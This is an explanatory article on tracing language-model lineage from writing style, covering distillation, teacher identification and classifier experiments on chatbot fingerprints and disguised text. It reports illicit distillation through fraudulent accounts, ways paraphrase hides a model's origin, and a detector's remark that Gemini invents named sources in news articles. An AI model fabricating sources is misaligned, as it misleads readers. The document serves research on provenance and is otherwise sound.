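# Tracing Model Lineage Through Stylistic Fingerprints and Idiosyncrasies

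## What it means to trace a model's lineage from its text

A large language model is a program that continues text, and different models continue it in recognisably different ways. They favour different words, sentence shapes and layouts, and they open and close their answers differently. A stylistic fingerprint is a pattern that helps to tell one model's text from another's. When a developer trains a new model on text that an older model wrote, the new model picks up some of the older one's habits, and an investigator who finds those habits may be able to trace them back to the older model.

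Tracing a model's lineage matters commercially because Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. It also matters to anyone who wants to know what went into a model, since developers often publish little about their training data. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that a released model does not by itself reveal whether its developer trained it on another model's answers, so someone has to infer it.

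### How a model gets its way of writing

Language models process and produce text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, a model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts.

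Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which continues a document competently but makes a poor assistant. Post-training refines the base model into an instruct model, which answers questions and follows requests. Developers increasingly look to post-training for gains in capability, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of the international scientific report of that name.

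Post-training used to rely on examples that people had written. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) describes how existing models now write instructions and answers for new ones, rewrite or discard documents, and grade the results.

Distillation is the clearest case. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) defines it as training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one, and accepts that it is a legitimate and common method, since AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. A developer sends prompts to the stronger model (the teacher) and stores them with its answers, then adjusts the weights of another model (the student) so that it gives those answers higher probability. This can be done with few answers. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026)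 used about a thousand to build each of its experimental students. An older form of distillation, described in *Efficient EUD Parsing* (2020), trains the student to match the teacher's full output probabilities, which outsiders normally cannot see in a commercial model. In disputes between companies, "distillation" means training on written outputs.

### Kinds of descent

"Lineage" covers several relations between models that the family metaphor tends to blur. A developer may take the weights of a model that someone else released and train them further. A company may release a new version of its own model, which may or may not reuse the earlier weights but is likely to share data and methods with the earlier version. A developer may distil a teacher model directly. Or a model may be trained on another model's text indirectly, through a third party's dataset or web pages containing machine-written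 prose.

Copied weights are the easiest of these to picture and may be the least common. Adhikesaven and colleagues built ModSleuth, a tool that traces a model's ancestry through its public documentation and the documentation of everything that went into it. For four unusually well-documented releases, it found 28 links in which weights were copied and 350 in which a model or dataset was used to generate, filter or otherwise process training data. An investigator who looked only for copied weights would have missed most of the ancestry of these four releases. The counts include only declared links, so the true numbers are probably higher, and four open projects may not resemble a closed commercial laboratory.

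The indirect links can be hard to see even for someone who has the documents. DR Tulu is a research model from the Allen Institute for AI. The main text of its paper attributes the training data to OpenAI models. An appendix mentions further data from a tool called ScholarQA. That tool's code uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default, so someone who read only the main text would miss the link to Anthropic.

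Some links between models probably leave no stylistic trace. Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct graded web pages for their educational value. A small classifier learned to imitate those grades and then filtered pages for a mathematics dataset called FineMath, which the developers of SmolLM3 used to train their model. Llama influenced which pages were in SmolLM3's training data but didn't write them, so there is no reason to expect SmolLM3 to sound like Llama as a result. A style test could correctly find no resemblance between the two models, but that would not rule out the dependency.

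### Attribution, identification and detection

Three tasks go by similar names. Source attribution means deciding which model wrote a given text. Teacher identification means deciding which of several candidate teachers a student model learned from, assuming it learned from one of them. Distillation detection doesn't make that assumption, so the investigator has to decide whether the student learned from any of the candidates at all.

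How easily a classifier can tell two models apart is a poor guide to whether one was distilled from the other, so success at source attribution does not carry over to distillation detection. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to separate the text of Mistral-NeMo 12B from that of its student, Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 8B. It was right 99.6% of the time, where chance would be 50%. For two other teacher–student pairs, the same method was right only 75% and 78% of the time.

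The same classifier also misleads in the opposite direction. Given a page from an unrelated model, it will still return one of the two Mistrals, because it is a closed-set test and must pick from a fixed list. An open-set test can also return "none of these".

Closed-set scores also mean little without the chance level, the accuracy that random guessing would reach. It is 50% for two equally frequent models and 12.5% for the eight model families in another of Modarres and colleagues' experiments. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) introduced the problem of identifying a language model's teacher from its outputs. They used five candidates, so guessing would score 20%. They acknowledge that their method assumes the true teacher is one of the candidates, but in a real dispute that is often what is contested.

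Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave leading models a single text and asked which model had written it, without listing candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for only 20% of texts from eight other companies. Opus 5.5 and two other strong detectors attributed many texts from openly released models to Claude, and in most of these cases they cited few of the traits that distinguish Claude's writing. Desai and colleagues read this as a detector falling back on a company it knows. Even without a list, the detectors seemed to choose from a few companies. A label of "Claude" on another company's text is therefore weak evidence of distillation until someone checks which traits the detector based it on.

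Detecting distillation is harder than identifying the teacher, even with the same models and method. In their controlled experiments, Rawat and colleagues identified the true teacher for all 19 students when they assumed it was among the candidates. When the procedure also had to establish that distillation had happened, it did so for 13 of the students.

Jang and colleagues' method, SCOUT, names the best-matching candidate only if it beats the runner-up by a set margin, and otherwise abstains. They take an abstention to mean that the text now available supports none of the candidates. A teacher may still have supplied answers at an earlier stage of training, and later training may have removed the evidence. If the list contains two close relatives, such as successive releases of one model, their text may be too similar to tell which was the teacher, whatever margin is chosen.

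### Likelihood and loss

Some of these methods count words or grammatical patterns. Others rest on likelihood, the probability that a model gives to a whole text. To compute it, take the probability that the model gives to each token in turn, given everything before it, and multiply. If a three-token answer receives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, its likelihood is 0.0625. Long texts have vanishingly small likelihoods, so researchers take the negative logarithm and divide by the number of tokens:

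loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

The three-token answer has a loss of about 0.92 with natural logarithms. A lower loss means the text is more predictable to that model.

Wadhwa and colleagues found that choosing the candidate teacher that gives a student's text the lowest loss does not reliably identify the real teacher. Google's Gemma, for instance, gave much higher perplexity (a rescaling of the loss) to summaries from a student that had learned from Gemma. Another method is to compute the student's loss on each teacher's answers, but Rawat and colleagues point out that some answers are easy for almost any model to predict, regardless of its teacher. They therefore subtract the loss of a reference model, an earlier or related version of the suspected student, so that only the difference between the two versions counts.

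*Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) uses a different method, ATLAS, which learns the patterns typical of text from each model family and then compares how likely a new text is under each set of patterns. In an extension of the experiments, ATLAS identified the known teacher of every distilled model tested. This is good performance at identification, but every model tested had a teacher, so the result doesn't show how often ATLAS would attribute one to a model that had none.

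### What an investigator can see

The choice of method depends a good deal on access to the model. Anyone who can query a model can collect its text, and SCOUT needs only text from the suspect and candidate models.

Token probabilities are scarcer. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers now reveal a probability only for the token the model produced. Rawat and colleagues' test needs more than this, because it uses the student's probabilities for a teacher's words, including words the student would not have produced. In practice, the test suits students whose developers have published the weights.

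An investigator who has two models' weights can compare them directly. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) does this to separate models of independent origin from models in the same series and models that share a base. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that such comparisons are significantly more reliable than methods that rely on outputs, and attributes the gap to the randomness of generated text. But weights don't settle every question of lineage. A student that learned only from a teacher's answers may contain none of the teacher's weights, and Jang and colleagues treat the ancestry of weights and the source of training answers as separate problems.

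The teacher's provider can also use its usage logs as evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It traced the accounts through IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and did not rely on how the companies' models write. A provider can use such logs to identify who collected a teacher's answers, which is impossible from stylistic analysis alone. The logs are weaker evidence of what was done with the answers, because training takes place on someone else's computers. Outsiders also cannot inspect the logs.

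### From style to values

Much of what people notice in an assistant's writing sounds like character. Desai and colleagues pooled the reasons their detectors gave, which described Claude as dryly witty and charitable to opposing views, and GPT as hedging and flagging gaps in the evidence. They also described Gemini as inventing named sources and quotations in news articles, which is conduct as much as style. Three detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude, citing dry wit among their reasons, so it is natural to suppose that Kimi K3 has inherited some of Claude's outlook as well.

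That inference has several steps, and each could fail separately. The resemblance has to be real rather than a false positive from a detector. It has to come from distillation rather than from a source both models share. The training has to have passed on dispositions as well as phrasing, and those dispositions have to govern the student's behavior in situations the teacher's answers didn't cover.

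Anthropic warns in its announcement that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to retain the original's safeguards, such as those meant to stop people from using AI to develop biological weapons. The company offers no test of this claim, which also helps its case for export controls. But it is conceivable that a student model could code and joke like Claude and still help with a request that Claude would refuse.

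## Telling five chatbots apart by their writing

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier that could tell five leading chatbots apart almost every time. Models might be expected to write alike, because nearly all of them share a basic architecture, learn by predicting the next token, and train on overlapping web text. The result matters for tracing lineage because a resemblance between two models is informative only if models normally write differently.

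### Earlier counts of words and grammar

Other researchers had already treated models as authors with recognisable styles. In *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024) applied methods that scholars use to settle disputed authorship among people. They counted short runs of words, characters and parts of speech (such as determiner, adjective, noun) in five published collections of human and machine text, then trained a classifier made of many small decision trees on the counts. In two tests of whether a text came from a human or one of two models, the classifier's average F1 scores were 0.94 and 0.91. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, and 1 is perfect.

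Their most useful result for tracing lineage is that a model's family affected detection far more than the subject it wrote about. They trained a detector to separate one model's text from human text, then tried it on other models. The share of machine texts it caught fell by only 0.01 on average for a model from the same family writing about unfamiliar subjects, but by 0.62 for a model from a different family writing about familiar ones.

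Some model families were more uniform in style than others. McGovern and colleagues measured how much each model's use of parts of speech differed from that of human writers, on a scale where 0 means no difference. Meta's LLaMA models with 13, 30 and 65 billion parameters scored 0.056, 0.055 and 0.053. Scores in another Meta family, OPT, ranged from 0.048 to 0.162, so models in the same family do not always share a style. Because further training for chat also changed a model's profile without changing its architecture, McGovern and colleagues suggested that fingerprints may come from the training data.

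Most of these tests were meant to distinguish human writing from machine writing. Sun and colleagues left out human authors and tried only to identify which model had written a text.

### The five-chatbot experiment

The researchers gave the same prompts to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, xAI's Grok-2, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The prompts came from UltraChat, a public collection of dialogues and instructions. Between November 2024 and February 2025, the researchers collected 11,000 answers from each chatbot, using 10,000 to train the classifier and 1,000 to test it. All five models date from 2024, and their makers have since released several newer generations.

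The classifier builds on a text-embedding model, which turns a passage into a long list of numbers (a vector) so that similar passages get similar vectors. Sun and colleagues chose LLM2vec, which computes a vector for each token in an answer, up to the first 512. The classifier averages these vectors, converts the average into one score per chatbot with a final layer, and picks the chatbot with the highest score. Training adjusts the final layer and a small set of weights added to the embedding model until the scores agree with the known authors. The researchers don't specify which features of the text the classifier should use.

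Against a chance level of 20%, the classifier scored 97.1%, which is about 145 mistakes in 5,000 answers. With only two chatbots to choose between, where chance is 50%, its accuracy (in %) was as follows:

| | Claude | Grok | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 99.3 | 97.7 | 98.7 | 97.2 |
| **Claude** | | 99.7 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| **Grok** | | | 99.4 | 98.7 |
| **Gemini** | | | | 99.9 |

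GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were the hardest pair for the classifier to separate, but this matters little. The classifier still told them apart with few errors, and its accuracy was only half a percentage point higher for GPT-4o and Grok-2, a difference of about ten answers in 2,000.

People find the task much harder. The researchers themselves were right only 60% to 70% of the time when choosing between two models, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles*. So a reader's impression that two chatbots sound alike is poor evidence that they write alike.

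Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment on four smaller models with public weights: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The classifier scored 96.3% on the instruct versions and 87.3% on the base versions, compared with 25% for random guessing. Across all the cross-family tests, it scored below 90% on only one pair, base Llama and base Qwen, at 81.7%. It scored 97.8% on the instruct versions of those two models. The base models were continuing web documents while the instruct models were answering requests, so the comparison is not perfectly clean. Still, it suggests that post-training adds a good deal to a model's fingerprint. Developers also commonly use text from other models during post-training.

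Models from one developer were harder to separate. Accuracy in telling apart four sizes of Qwen2.5 instruct model, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, was 59.8%, again with a chance level of 25%. For pairs of these models, accuracy ranged from 63.1% for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models to 85.5% for the 14- and 72-billion ones. In 2026, Modarres and colleagues found a similar drop among Llama models.

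### Where the signal lies

Much of the signal is at the start of an answer. Given only the first token, the classifier picked the right chatbot about half the time. GPT-4o tended to open with "Certainly" or "Sure", and Claude with a reference to the material in the prompt, such as "According to the text". Accuracy rose as the classifier received more of each answer, and levelled off after about 256 tokens. A set of very short answers can also be enough. *Forty Questions* (2026) used forty one-word answers to pick the right model out of 94, with 92.5% accuracy.

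To find out which phrases distinguish the chatbots, Sun and colleagues replaced the embedding model with a simpler method that relies on phrases anyone can inspect. They gave every word and every pair of adjacent words in an answer a TF-IDF weight, which rises with the number of times the phrase occurs in that answer and falls with the number of answers that contain it. A logistic regression then learned how strongly each phrase counts for or against each chatbot. Adding up these contributions identified the right chatbot 85.5% of the time.

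Phrases characteristic of GPT-4o included "such as", "certainly" and "overall", and Claude's included "here", "according to" and "based on". A conference poster by Sun and colleagues lists "below is", "in summary" and "for example" among those for DeepSeek-V3. Most of these phrases introduce or connect ideas and could appear in an answer on any subject. Even the most common English words helped tell the chatbots apart, since Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other four.

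In one example, the five chatbots answered a question about whether polar bears could migrate if the Arctic changed too drastically. All five described the bears as "highly specialized" and gave overlapping reasons for doubt. Claude gave its reasons in one short paragraph. GPT-4o wrote five numbered points with bold headings, then a conclusion. Grok wrote six numbered points, three further considerations (one about hybrids with grizzly bears) and a summary. Gemini began by saying that large-scale migration was highly unlikely, then used bullet points. DeepSeek's first sentence was close to GPT-4o's, and it also used numbered points with bold headings.

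Layout can help identify a chatbot even without the words. Chatbots mark headings, lists and bold text with symbols from a notation called Markdown. Sun and colleagues kept those symbols, replaced everything else with "xxx", and trained a new classifier on the result. It identified the chatbot 73.1% of the time. Many of Claude's answers had no bold text or headings, and Gemini used italics much more than the others.

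They altered the answers in several other ways too, and trained a fresh classifier on each kind of altered text. The table gives its accuracy (in %):

| What the classifier received | Five chatbots (chance 20%) | Four instruct models (chance 25%) | Four base models (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 97.1 | 96.3 | 87.3 |
| Words only, without punctuation or layout | 95.1 | 93.8 | 75.4 |
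| The same words in random order | 88.9 | 88.9 | 68.3 |
| The same letters in random order | 39.1 | 38.6 | 38.9 |
| Layout symbols only | 73.1 | 77.7 | 38.5 |
| Paraphrase by another model | 91.4 | 92.2 | 71.7 |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8 | 92.7 | 74.0 |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1 | 57.5 | 44.7 |

Shuffling the words in a chatbot's answer destroys its grammar and argument, but it lowered the classifier's accuracy by only about six points, so vocabulary alone provides most of the information the classifier needs. Shuffling the letters destroys the vocabulary too, and accuracy then drops to somewhat above chance, perhaps because shuffling doesn't change an answer's length. These results are consistent with McGovern and colleagues' finding that runs of characters were their strongest single type of evidence, because a run of three to five characters is often most of a word.

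Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini paraphrase, translate or summarise each answer. Accuracy stayed above 90% after paraphrase and translation, and they concluded that meaning matters more than exact wording in identifying a model. But their sample paraphrase of an answer about loneliness keeps the original's eleven numbered points in the same order, under bold headings, and layout alone gives 73% accuracy. The summaries are a fairer test of meaning because they put everything into one paragraph, and there accuracy fell to 58.1%. That is still nearly three times chance, so some of the signal probably does lie in what a chatbot includes, though less than the paraphrase figure suggests.

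Sun and colleagues also tried to describe the differences in ordinary language. They showed ChatGPT 35 pairs of answers, without naming the two chatbots that wrote them, and asked it to characterise each writer. ChatGPT described OpenAI's GPT-4o as detailed and heavily formatted, and Claude as concise and plain. Claude, Grok and Gemini broadly agreed when they were the judges, but they disagreed about tone. Grok found GPT-4o's writing warm and inviting, while Claude and Gemini both called it formal. Descriptions of a model's character depend partly on the judge, unlike counts of headings or of the word "certainly".

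### Length, format, prompts and settings

A classifier might reach 97% accuracy by relying on a trivial difference, such as one chatbot writing longer answers. Sun and colleagues checked several such possibilities, mostly on the four instruct models, where accuracy started at 96.3%.

They first added an instruction to answer in a single paragraph of at most 100 words, and accuracy fell only to 93.0%. When they instead asked for plain text with no lists, bold or other formatting, it fell to 91.4%. The models followed these instructions, so length and visible formatting can't account for most of the result.

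The classifier might also have learned something peculiar to the UltraChat prompts. To test this, the researchers collected answers to prompts from three other sources, two of them logs of real conversations between people and chatbots. They trained a classifier on each of the four sources and tested it on all of them. The lowest accuracy was 88.3%, for a classifier trained on Cosmopedia, a collection meant for generating synthetic text, and tested on LmsysChat, a set of real conversations. A classifier trained on LmsysChat scored 91.8% on the same test, so training on different prompts lowered accuracy by only 3.5 percentage points.

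The last check concerned sampling, the way the software picks each token. Providers use different default settings, and the classifier could have been picking up those differences. Sun and colleagues generated answers from one model, Llama 3.1 8B, with four sampling methods. Accuracy in telling pairs of methods apart ranged from 50.0% to 59.6%, where chance is 50%. With five settings of temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is, accuracy was 37.9%, where chance is 20%. Sampling has a slight effect on the text, but it is far too weak to explain the near-perfect separation of the five chatbots.

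These results are good evidence that the fingerprints are real and not confined to one feature of the text. The test conditions were fairly favorable, though, because the classifier had 10,000 examples from each model and the true author was always one of the candidates.

### When the true author is missing

Sun and colleagues ran one experiment without that second advantage. They added Microsoft's Phi-4 to the five chatbots. For each of the six models, they trained a classifier on the other five and then gave it text from the one left out. This was still a closed-set test, so the classifier had to name one of the five models it was trained on.

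The classifier assigned 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT, and it also strongly tended to assign Claude's and Gemini's answers to ChatGPT. It assigned 76.0% of DeepSeek's answers and 55.9% of ChatGPT's to Phi-4, which was trained on a large amount of synthetic text. Sun and colleagues offer the method as a way to measure how similar models are. They also found that a model trained on another model's answers picks up its habits, so the results might seem to show which models learned from which.

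I think the pattern is evidence against that reading. If a classifier attributes text from three rival companies' chatbots to ChatGPT, the reason may only be that ChatGPT's style was closest to the average chatbot's at the time. The 82.8% share also measures Grok's similarity to ChatGPT only relative to the other options on the list. When the same kind of classifier had examples of both chatbots, it could tell them apart 97.7% of the time.

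### The same test on newer models

*Who's Behind the Text?* comes closest to repeating Sun and colleagues' study on recent models. A team at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology ran the same method on texts of 90 to 220 words from GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. On the model versions and kinds of writing used in training, the method scored 99.56%, with chance again at 20%. On two new kinds of writing, patents and answers from the Stack Exchange forums, it scored 95.04%.

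Accuracy fell much further on new versions of the models. A classifier trained on the oldest of four versions in each family was 71.98% accurate on the three later ones, and 65.27% accurate when the kind of writing changed as well. The team's own method, ATLAS, reached 74.27% in that hardest case. A family's style evidently changes enough between releases to reduce the accuracy of a classifier trained only on an old one. An investigator who suspects distillation therefore needs samples from the version of the teacher that was available when the student was trained.

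Desai and colleagues got better results across versions without training a classifier. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, and for 35.1% of texts from the other eight companies' models. It named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026, usually naming an older model from the same company instead. For three models released before mid-2025, it was right 64% of the time. A company's style seems to carry over between releases well enough for a strong model to recognise it, while the marks of a particular release are hard to identify until its text has been in circulation for a while.

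These detectors cite different habits from the "certainly" and "according to" of 2024. For GPT, they cite aphorisms, one-line paragraphs in stories, and news articles that leave out the comma before "and" in a list. For Claude, they cite spaces around dashes and stories that end quietly, and for Gemini, stacked adjectives and mixed curly and straight quotation marks. One older habit has apparently lasted, since Claude Opus 5.5 cites Gemini's italics, which Sun and colleagues noticed two years earlier.

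Accuracy was lower in *Beyond Via* (Geng, Dong and Poibeau, 2026), which reused Sun and colleagues' code on a narrower task, in which models polished the abstracts of 2,000 scientific papers. Using BERT, an older embedding model, the classifier identified the correct model 78.6% of the time among four earlier models and 63.0% among four newer ones (GPT-5 nano, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5). Chance was 25% in both cases. Geng and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that models are becoming more alike.

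Both scores are low because a model that edits someone else's abstract has little room for its own phrasing, the output was plain text, and there were far fewer examples to learn from. BERT is also a weaker starting point than LLM2vec, scoring 91.1% on Sun and colleagues' five chatbots compared with 97.1%. These factors don't explain why the newer models were harder to separate than the earlier ones under the same conditions. But this is one task and mostly small models, and accuracy was higher on longer text. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) describes conversations of 1,000 rounds in which the models' output became less and less varied. A classifier trained on shorter conversations still identified the model with 97.42% accuracy from a set of five that included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra.

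## Closely related models and disguised text

Distinguishing five rival chatbots is fairly easy when they answer in their usual manner. In a dispute about lineage, the models may be related and someone may have edited the text. Modarres and colleagues studied both difficulties in October 2026. They varied how similar the candidate models were, from rival families to slightly altered copies of one model, and how much evidence the text retained, from the raw answer to a paraphrase without punctuation or layout.

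### What the classifier measured

The researchers gave 799 open-ended prompts to 19 models from eight families. Their main comparison used one model per family: Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3 32B, Mistral Small 3.2, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1. They trained a classifier on the answers to four fifths of the prompts, about 640 answers per model, and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every answer had been tested once. The classifier was a logistic regression, the same simple method Sun and colleagues had used to find characteristic phrases.

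The features came in four groups. Behavioural features are 25 counts and ratios covering an answer's length, paragraphs, headings, lists, punctuation and repeated phrases. Stylometric features describe vocabulary and grammar in general terms, such as how varied the words are, how many are pronouns, and which sequences of parts of speech recur. Lexical features record the wording itself by counting words, pairs of adjacent words and runs of three to five characters.

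The semantic features are the vector that an OpenAI embedding model computed for each answer. This vector evidently reflects style as well as meaning, because accuracy with these features fell from 60.8% to 56.2% after a step that removed only formatting.

### Disguising an answer

The table follows an invented one-sentence answer through the main disguises.

| Version | What changes | The invented answer |
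|---|---|---|
| Raw | Nothing | Certainly! **Sea otters** hold hands while they sleep, so the current cannot pull them apart. |
| Trimmed | Words at both ends go | **Sea otters** hold hands while they sleep, so the current cannot pull them |
| Unformatted | Bold, headings and list marks go too | Sea otters hold hands while they sleep, so the current cannot pull them |
| Bare | Capitals and punctuation go too | sea otters hold hands while they sleep so the current cannot pull them |
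| Paraphrased | GPT-4o mini rewrites the raw answer | Sure! **Sea otters** link paws as they sleep to stop the current from separating them. |
| Paraphrased and bare | The paraphrase loses everything that the bare version loses | sea otters link paws as they sleep to stop the current from separating |

Trimming removes one word from each end of an answer this short, but fifteen from each end of any answer over 50 words. About 95% of the real answers are over 50 words.

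With all four groups of features combined, the classifier picked the right model for 81.4% of raw answers and 55.9% of the most heavily disguised ones. Guessing would score 12.5%. The accuracies (in %) were as follows:

| Version | Behavioural | Stylometric | Lexical | Semantic | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 52.4 | 60.7 | 80.1 | 66.0 | 81.4 |
| Trimmed | 48.8 | 58.9 | 76.3 | 60.8 | 76.1 |
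| Unformatted | 41.9 | 56.3 | 72.5 | 56.2 | 71.9 |
| Bare | 25.6 | 49.6 | 67.8 | 50.9 | 67.0 |
| Paraphrased | 48.1 | 53.3 | 68.2 | 57.8 | 71.9 |
| Paraphrased and bare | 23.1 | 41.8 | 53.9 | 41.9 | 55.9 |

Wording is the most durable evidence. In the bare version, the lexical features alone did slightly better than all four groups together. Paraphrasing weakens the lexical features but barely affects the behavioural ones, because the researchers told GPT-4o mini to keep the length and the arrangement of paragraphs and lists. Each disguise leaves much of the evidence that the other removes, so using both reduces accuracy the most. Some of the remaining accuracy probably comes from content, since GPT-4o mini was also told to keep every claim and example.

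Modarres and colleagues recomputed the features for every version, and apparently trained and tested the classifier on text with the same disguise. An investigator might lack this advantage, since they usually wouldn't know how an author had altered a suspicious text, or how a developer had rewritten a teacher's answers before training a student on them.

*Who's Behind the Text?* tests classifiers on altered text after training them only on unaltered news articles written by seven open models. When each model rewrote its own articles, ATLAS still attributed 98.8% of them to the correct model, and Sun and colleagues' method 79.5%. When the models revised and continued articles by people, the figures were only 41.9% and 28.6%. A model that rewrites its own work adds more of its own style, so the first result is weak evidence that either method would withstand paraphrasing by someone else.

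Modarres and colleagues got their best results by averaging the embedding vectors of all eight models' answers to each prompt, then subtracting this average from each answer's vector. The resulting vector represents how an answer differs from the typical answer to that prompt. Accuracy was 83.8% on raw text and 59.4% on text that was both paraphrased and bare. They treat the method as a diagnostic because it needs every candidate's answer to the same prompt, which nobody has for an anonymous text. This is less of an obstacle in a lineage investigation, since the investigator can often give the same prompts to the suspected student and all the candidate teachers.

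### Why the scores are lower than in 2025

Modarres and colleagues' 81.4% is lower than the 97.1% that Sun and colleagues achieved on five chatbots, and most of the gap probably comes from the method. Sun and colleagues reached 97.1% by fine-tuning an embedding model on 10,000 answers per chatbot. Their own logistic regression scored only 85.5%. Modarres and colleagues did not fine-tune their embedding model, had about a sixteenth as many answers, and had to separate eight models rather than five. Replacing their regression with a small neural network raised accuracy only to 82.0%.

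*Who's Behind the Text?* tested Sun and colleagues' method with 1,000 training texts per family instead of about 30,000, on a set that included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Accuracy fell only from 99.5% to 95.4%, so this kind of classifier can still easily tell these newer models apart with far fewer examples.

The choice of models and prompts may explain some of the remaining difference. Modarres and colleagues used eight models, two of which, Gemma and Gemini, come from Google, and some of their prompts left the models little freedom in how to write. The lower scores in their study are not good evidence that fingerprints have faded since 2025.

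### Models from the same family

The combined features distinguished between pairs of Llama models with 61.4% to 72.1% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The hardest pair to separate was Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, which differ in size but belong to the same generation. The easiest was Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 4 Maverick.

Other families varied much more. Accuracy was 62.3% for Qwen3 8B and 14B, 79.4% for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and 82.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Two releases of Mistral Small, both with 24 billion parameters, could be told apart 94.4% of the time. An investigator evidently can't infer much about how similar two models' text will be from the fact that they share a developer.

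### Students and their teachers

The classifier distinguished Mistral NeMo 12B from its student Minitron 8B 99.6% of the time, compared with 77.9% for Gemma 2 27B and its student Gemma 2 2B, and 74.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and its student Minitron 4B. Even the Llama teacher and student were easier to tell apart than any of the ordinary Llama pairs.

The students may still have had their teachers' habits, because a two-way classifier needs only some consistent difference between two bodies of text. To recognise descent, an investigator has to check whether the student resembles this teacher more than it resembles other models. Suppose a student picks up its teacher's favourite phrases but writes answers half as long. A classifier could separate the two by length alone, but the phrases would still distinguish both from every other model.

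*Who's Behind the Text?* measured resemblance this way in the test where ATLAS identified every known teacher. The test covered six public student models, two each that had learned from GPT, Claude and Gemini, and ATLAS assigned between 63.3% and 93.6% of each student's texts to its teacher's family. One GPT student was built on Qwen and the other on Llama, so a shared base model can't explain why ATLAS assigned both to GPT.

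The wide spread between Modarres and colleagues' three pairs probably comes more from the rest of each student's training than from distillation. According to *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024), NVIDIA made both Minitron students from the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo 12B, which it first trained further on its own data. It then cut each network down and trained the smaller version with the larger one as teacher.

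NVIDIA further trained the chat version of the Mistral student on data generated by another of its models, Nemotron-340B-Instruct. The student may never have learned from any of Mistral NeMo's chat answers, and a model seems to get much of its style from post-training.

The 99.6% may also have a simpler explanation, such as rambling or repetitive output from the student. In the bare version, behavioural features can measure little except length and repetition, yet on their own they separated the Mistral pair 98.4% of the time. Base models are prone to both rambling and repetition, and Modarres and colleagues don't specify whether the student was the base or the chat version. Sun and colleagues could tell the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5 7B apart with 96.8% accuracy.

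NVIDIA used the same method and dataset for the Llama student, but that student was much harder to separate from its teacher. Google made both models in the third pair, and *Gemma 2* (2024) confirms that the company trained the smaller one with distillation.

### Slightly altered copies of one model

The closest relatives in the study were copies of a single model with different amounts of extra training. The researchers used LoRA, a cheap method of adaptation that leaves a model's original weights W₀ alone and learns an update ΔW to add to them. By multiplying the update by a number α between 0 and 1, they could make a series of models that moved gradually away from the original:

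W = W₀ + α ΔW

They trained updates for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 1,200 worked mathematics problems, then had each version answer the general prompts from the main experiment. As α rose, the adapted models became easier to distinguish from the original. Lexical features distinguished the adapted models from the original with an average accuracy of 60.2% for Llama and 70.5% for Qwen. For versions with neighbouring values of α, accuracy was 51.5% for Llama and 56.5% for Qwen, where chance is 50%.

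Even a little training on mathematics changed how these models wrote about other subjects. But the change was gradual, and it was larger for Qwen than for Llama, so it would be hard to set one similarity threshold that identified altered copies of every model.

### Short texts and unfamiliar prompts

The researchers also measured how accuracy depends on length for texts that were both paraphrased and bare, using answers of at least 400 words. Fifty words from the beginning or middle gave about 22% accuracy, the last fifty gave 27%, and the full answer gave about 50%. The end was the most informative part at every length they tried, whereas Sun and colleagues had found a strong signal in the first word. Trimming may explain the difference, since it removes stock openings such as "Certainly".

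To test the classifier on unfamiliar prompts, Modarres and colleagues divided their prompts into four sets, trained it on three and tested it on the fourth. Accuracy on raw text averaged 75.5%, compared with 81.4% when the training prompts came from all four sets.

The kind of task made a much bigger difference. One set had 40 prompts for each of five tasks, and accuracy on it was as follows:

| Task | Accuracy (%) |
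|---|---|
| Argument or advice | 95.3 |
| Creative writing | 87.8 |
| Explanation | 84.7 |
| Combining supplied notes | 39.4 |
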